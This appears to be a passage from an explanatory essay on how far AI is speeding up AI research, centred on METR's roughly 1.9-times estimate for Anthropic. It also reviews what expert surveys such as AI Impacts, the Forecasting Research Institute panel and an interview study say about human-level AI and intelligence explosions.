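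People still directed most of the research. Staff told METR that AI sped it up mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would play a larger role soon. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

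According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The unreleased models strengthened the evidence for acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump in the spring and otherwise no change in pace. Ramez Naam saw no acceleration in the public evidence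 in September.

### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, so most readers can't check it. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

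Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the study's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make the study harder to check but defended them as a trade-off. He promised that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

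Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to appear fast, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. However, METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. The redactions limit what outsiders can verify, but there is no sign that Anthropic dictated the conclusion.

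The choice of tests matters more. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. A speed-up of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. The frequently quoted "twice as fast" omits this uncertainty, though METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers much of it.

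The result also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two earlier calculations that Anthropic made when Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. If the faster trend starts with Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second calculation relies heavily on one very good model that came out two months after Opus 4.6. The later models support the smaller figure, since 1.9 is close to 1.86.

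*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged two ways its estimate could be too high. One is that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train on. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast at these tasks but no faster at choosing research directions, the index would rise as METR found, but it would not show that choosing research directions was still an obstacle.

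The other is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. Epoch's public index gives some reason to doubt that progress was so slow, because industry-wide progress had sped up in April 2024. But Anthropic might have been slower than the industry at first and then caught up, which would also help explain why including other companies lowers the estimate. METR added that its figure could instead prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

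The objection that rising spending explains the faster pace is harder to assess. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace only if its growth sped up, and METR is confident that it didn't. But a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and the computing power to run AI agents. Agents are AI labour, so the progress that results from spending on them does count as AI speeding up research. However, it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because the money comes from outside.

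Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's figure for the company. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its earlier survey of AI users (METR, 2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before.

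Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code produced instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, although some of his colleagues disagreed. In a simple version of such a calculation, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of all other inputs. Eight times as much code then produces 2.8 times as much research. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, useful code has only quadrupled, and research output doubles.

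Even if staff were 12 times as productive at their own work, the company would not necessarily advance 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of the research process twelvefold but leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole then goes about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to what METR found, and to the limit of 2 that applies however much AI speeds up the first half.

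A doubled pace of research could mean that AI has only begun to speed up research, or that it has already delivered most of the gain that the slow parts of the process allow. METR found no significant bottleneck, which favours the first possibility, but it had low confidence in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### What a doubled pace would change

Permanently doubling the pace of AI progress would not be an intelligence explosion, because it would fit two years of progress into one year, while an explosion would fit them into months. It would still shorten very long timelines. If Clara, the invented researcher who expects human-level AI around 2140, means that 114 years of work remain at the old pace, then working 1.9 times as fast would finish it in 60 years, in 2086, even without further acceleration. Working 1.4 times as fast would finish it in 2107. Her date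 moves into this century if the pace stays more than about 1.5 times as fast.

Clara can reply that the work that matters most is not speeding up at all. If machines lack some ability that no current test measures, faster gains on well-specified tasks may not help them gain it. Such a gap would be a hidden obstacle like any other, so she would have to name a milestone for it.

If METR's estimate is right about the role of AI, it counts more directly against Boris, who expects AI researchers only to keep progress at its old pace. He could still answer that the speed-up will fade as research gets harder. The next year or two of data should help to decide this. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at about 1.9 times the old rate, AI will have made progress faster without setting off a self-reinforcing acceleration. A fall back towards the old rate, despite better AI researchers and continued growth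 in compute, would support Boris. A rise to three and then five times the old rate, without faster growth in staff or compute, would be strong evidence that an explosion had begun.

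## What surveys of experts show

The most quoted forecasters, whether they predict 2027 or well after 2100, are not typical of their field. Surveys give a better idea of how many experts hold each view, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### From a sceptical panel to the first polls

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. According to the panel's interim report of August 2009, the members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. The report contained no dates and no count of opinions, so readers can't tell whether the members thought an explosion impossible or just remote.

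Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the society's president at the time, co-chaired the panel. He also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion might come soon. His co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The idea has clearly become respectable at the top of the field, but the 22 authors chose to sign, so their names don't show how many other researchers agree.

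The first widely cited figures come from polls that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a reissue of their earlier paper, reports about 170 replies from four groups, including people at a conference on general AI and the field's most cited authors. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of such a machine by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Only about 4 per cent said the chance would never reach 50 per cent.

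People who attend a conference on general AI probably think it is achievable, but the most cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, only ten years later than the conference attendees did. So a few years after the sceptical panel, most respondents expected both human-level AI and superintelligence this century. This doesn't mean they expected an intelligence explosion, since 30 years is long enough for steady progress to lead from human-level AI to superintelligence.

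### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, has run the largest series of surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. In a second question, AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every occupation.

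For each question, the group fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year when the average reaches 50 per cent.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

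The forecast date for all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The group widened its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023, so the 2022 and 2023 surveys aren't perfectly comparable. But the 2024 survey used the same six venues, and its date was another five years earlier.

AI Impacts did not publish the results of its 2024 survey until September 2026. The group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Respondents answered in December 2024, before nearly all the progress that convinced some forecasters an explosion is close. A survey today might well give an earlier date.

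The low response rate is a more serious problem. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI often ignored the 2023 survey, and that they would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. The group found that most kinds of researcher it could compare had replied at similar rates. This is some evidence against bias from traits like seniority, but it doesn't rule out bias from opinions about AI, because the opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown.

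Suppose, for illustration, that only a tenth of those invited replied, and that 80 per cent of them expect human-level AI before 2100. People who do not expect it by then would be a majority of everyone invited only if they made up more than 53 per cent of those who did not reply, compared with 20 per cent of those who did. Such a difference is possible, but it is much larger than a mild reluctance to answer surveys would produce. There is also a bias in the other direction, since the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

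### How the question changes the date

Any occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date by which experts expect machines to be able to do every occupation should therefore be no later than the date they give for every task. Instead, it was 105 years later in the 2022 survey, 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. The researchers who ran the surveys say they don't know why the gap is so large.

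Answers to the two questions may conflict partly because the questions bring different things to mind. People who get the occupations question start by thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, and about which job will be automated last. It is easy to imagine something going wrong with a robot surgeon. "Every task" is more abstract and may bring to mind things computers already do well. Only some participants got the occupations question, for which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 774 responses, so few people would have noticed that their answers conflicted.

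Optimists and pessimists can therefore both find support in the same survey. In 2022, AI researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2059 but did not expect full automation until 2164. The question about tasks is somewhat more useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, because AI research doesn't require automating jobs such as surgery, but neither question is about when AI will take over AI research.

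AI Impacts also varies how it asks for the forecast. It gives half the respondents a probability, such as 50 per cent, and asks for a year, and gives the other half a number of years and asks for a probability. The second version tends to produce later dates. A researcher who would name 2045 as the year with even odds might give only a 30 per cent chance if asked about the next 20 years, perhaps because 20 years sounds short. The group combines the two sets of answers, so its headline date is a compromise between them.

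The dates also depend on the assumption that science continues undisrupted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, attaches this condition to its forecast for human-level AI, so the forecast doesn't account for wars or bans on AI research. A respondent who thinks that governments will stop AI development in 2035 could give an early date and still expect no intelligence explosion this century.

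The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions every few months. In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which defined AGI as AI that is better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expects it in 2047.

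The experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, not 50 per cent, because the 2050 date is the midpoint only for the 80 per cent of cases in which AGI arrives by 2100. If the other 40 percentage points are spread evenly over the next fifty years, the chance reaches 50 per cent around 2062. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. The comparable date from AI Impacts is 2042, twenty years earlier, even though its definition also includes physical work. AI Impacts and the Institute asked different people, and the Institute's panellists had to allow for disruption and for the time it takes experts to agree.

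The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described AI. The rapid scenario included AI that does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. After readers criticised this, the Institute changed the wording in *Introducing LEAP* to match the question.

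### Hanson's informal poll

The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. He based this estimate on the answers of about a dozen experienced AI researchers, whom he had asked over several years how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

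Hanson reasonably thought that people know more about past progress in their own subfield than about future progress in AI as a whole. His result is a reason to be cautious about the other surveys. At about the same time, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates only a few decades away. If both groups were typical of the field, researchers who named a date expected a sharp acceleration that most of Hanson's respondents had not seen in their own subfields.

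But nobody can say that a field has gone 5 per cent of the way without knowing how long the whole way is. A language researcher in 2012 could not have known that most of the remaining distance to fluent translation would be covered within about ten years. The estimate also assumes a steady pace. If a field covers twice as much distance in each 20-year period as in the one before, the remaining 90 or 95 per cent takes about 50 to 70 years instead of 180 to 380. Hanson's poll was also small and informal, and he conducted most of it before deep learning became the field's main approach. It helps explain why a careful person in 2012 could expect centuries of work, but it is poor evidence about how much remains in 2026.

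### Whether researchers accept the argument

Few surveys include a direct question about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asks some of its respondents to judge the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, a little over half gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The share was almost the same in 2016.

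Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, but researchers' opinion of the argument for an intelligence explosion hardly changed. Many of them had come to agree with Anna and Boris about when human-level AI would arrive, but not with Anna about what would happen next.

If there is an 80 per cent chance of human-level AI this century, as the Institute's median expert thinks, and about an even chance that an explosion follows, the chance of an explosion by 2100 is about 40 per cent. This estimate is crude because it combines two surveys, and the question about an explosion covers technology in general rather than AI alone. The estimate would be higher if it included slower explosions. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of tenfold faster technological progress within two years of human-level AI, but an 80 per cent chance within 30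 years. Only a minority of experts appear to doubt that human-level AI will arrive this century, but close to half might doubt that a sudden explosion will follow.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can help create a better version of itself and then repeat the process with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent said such AI already exists, 21 per cent expected it within two years and 35 per cent in three to 25 years. About 17 per cent, including the 3 per cent who said never, did not predict it within 25 years, though some of them may have had no opinion.

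The same survey counts against a common reason for expecting a long wait, which is that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Fifty-two per cent thought that it did, but 66 per cent thought that AGI existed already or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent held both views. The sample is small, and the researchers answered online, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But evidently some researchers who think AGI requires a breakthrough don't expect the breakthrough to take a century.

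### The interview study

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 to find out why researchers disagree (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

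Seventeen of the 25 participants expected AI to assist programmers at first, then to work more independently and eventually to make scientific discoveries. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the 25 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

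Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought that data might limit how far self-improvement could go.

Field and colleagues also had a category for people who thought the path depended on unknown difficulties, but nobody was placed in it. The academics who expected obstacles could name them, which suggests that researchers argue from unknown obstacles less often than from known ones. But an AI model, Claude, helped to sort the answers, and the study didn't check whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

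Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers said that their leaders encourage discussion of self-improvement, and one described repeatedly seeing arguments for a slowdown turn out to be false. Academics said that their colleagues have heard too many broken promises about AI and that their culture rewards criticism. One PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". The company researchers' view should count for more if they have seen better evidence, but if each group is mostly repeating what its colleagues say, agreement among seven researchers is little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one.

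The study can't show how common either view is. It invited 182 people, and only 14 per cent agreed to take part. It found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through recommendations and personal contacts. A researcher who considers the whole idea silly is less likely to have written such a paper or to spend an hour discussing it.

### Who counts as an expert

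Richard Hanania says in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI researchers don't have one about the risk of extinction. They don't have one about an intelligence explosion either, so anyone who wants to defer to experts has to decide which ones to follow.

Publishing at a machine learning conference is good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work, but weaker evidence that they can judge how much a million extra researchers would speed up a field, which economists study, or turn an uncertain trend into a probability, which forecasters do. Even people who study acceleration disagree about how to interpret the evidence. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would conclude about future acceleration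 from various hypothetical test results.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they have different beliefs about history and how technology changes, and that policymakers should therefore consult a wider range of experts. Fisher and Severini are right that someone can understand neural networks perfectly and still have a naive view of how technologies develop. But part of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about things researchers can measure, such as whether machine labour can replace computing power for experiments, and historians have no special advantage on those questions.

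Historians can make the same mistakes as engineers. Fisher and Severini describe how Henry Adams, a historian writing in the 1900s, noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and generalised this into a law of acceleration that covered human thought. He predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Experts may also benefit from their forecasts. Staff at AI companies often own shares, and their employers need investors to believe in rapid progress. Some participants in the interview study made this point, and others said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused AI executives who warn of danger of wanting regulations to keep out competitors. But investors who would lose money from strict regulation also have a reason to call the danger remote. Academics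 risk their reputations, and one company researcher said that people in universities worry about losing funding if they discuss the subject.

A biased expert can still be right, so it is more useful to look for people whose views go against their interests or surroundings, such as the professor who saw no obstacle and the company researcher who worried about data. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, and Douglas Hofstadter both seem to have reached conclusions they did not want to reach, but two cases are not much evidence.

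### Experts' forecasting records

Experts on AI have recently tended to expect too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters on many subjects. The specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This result alone doesn't prove that the specialists were badly wrong, because events with an 8.6 per cent chance happen about one time in twelve. But it favours their forecast over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one, and it favours a forecast of 50 per cent over theirs by about six to one.

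Other results also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. The next year they moved this to 2025, although chatbots could arguably do it already. The Institute has also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Someone who defers to these panels should therefore probably move their dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Test scores can improve faster than the ability to do useful research, so a panel might underestimate the scores and still be right about AGI. Many of the errors also came from the same surprise, the success of language models, so they are not independent. If forecasters could predict that their dates would keep getting earlier, they ought to change them now. But the forecast date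 for all tasks moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, so the later drop looks more like a reaction to one big surprise than a steady habit of guessing too late.

A good record on three-year forecasts does not show that someone is good at eighty-year ones. No one has a record of accurate predictions about 2100, and specialist forecasters still differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so knowing which expert to trust would remove only about half of it.

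Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent, and the gap has not closed since. In its June 2026 survey, the Institute asked the panel how METR's time horizon would grow in the near future. Those forecasts can be checked long before 2050, and checking them will show whether the experts are still underestimating progress.
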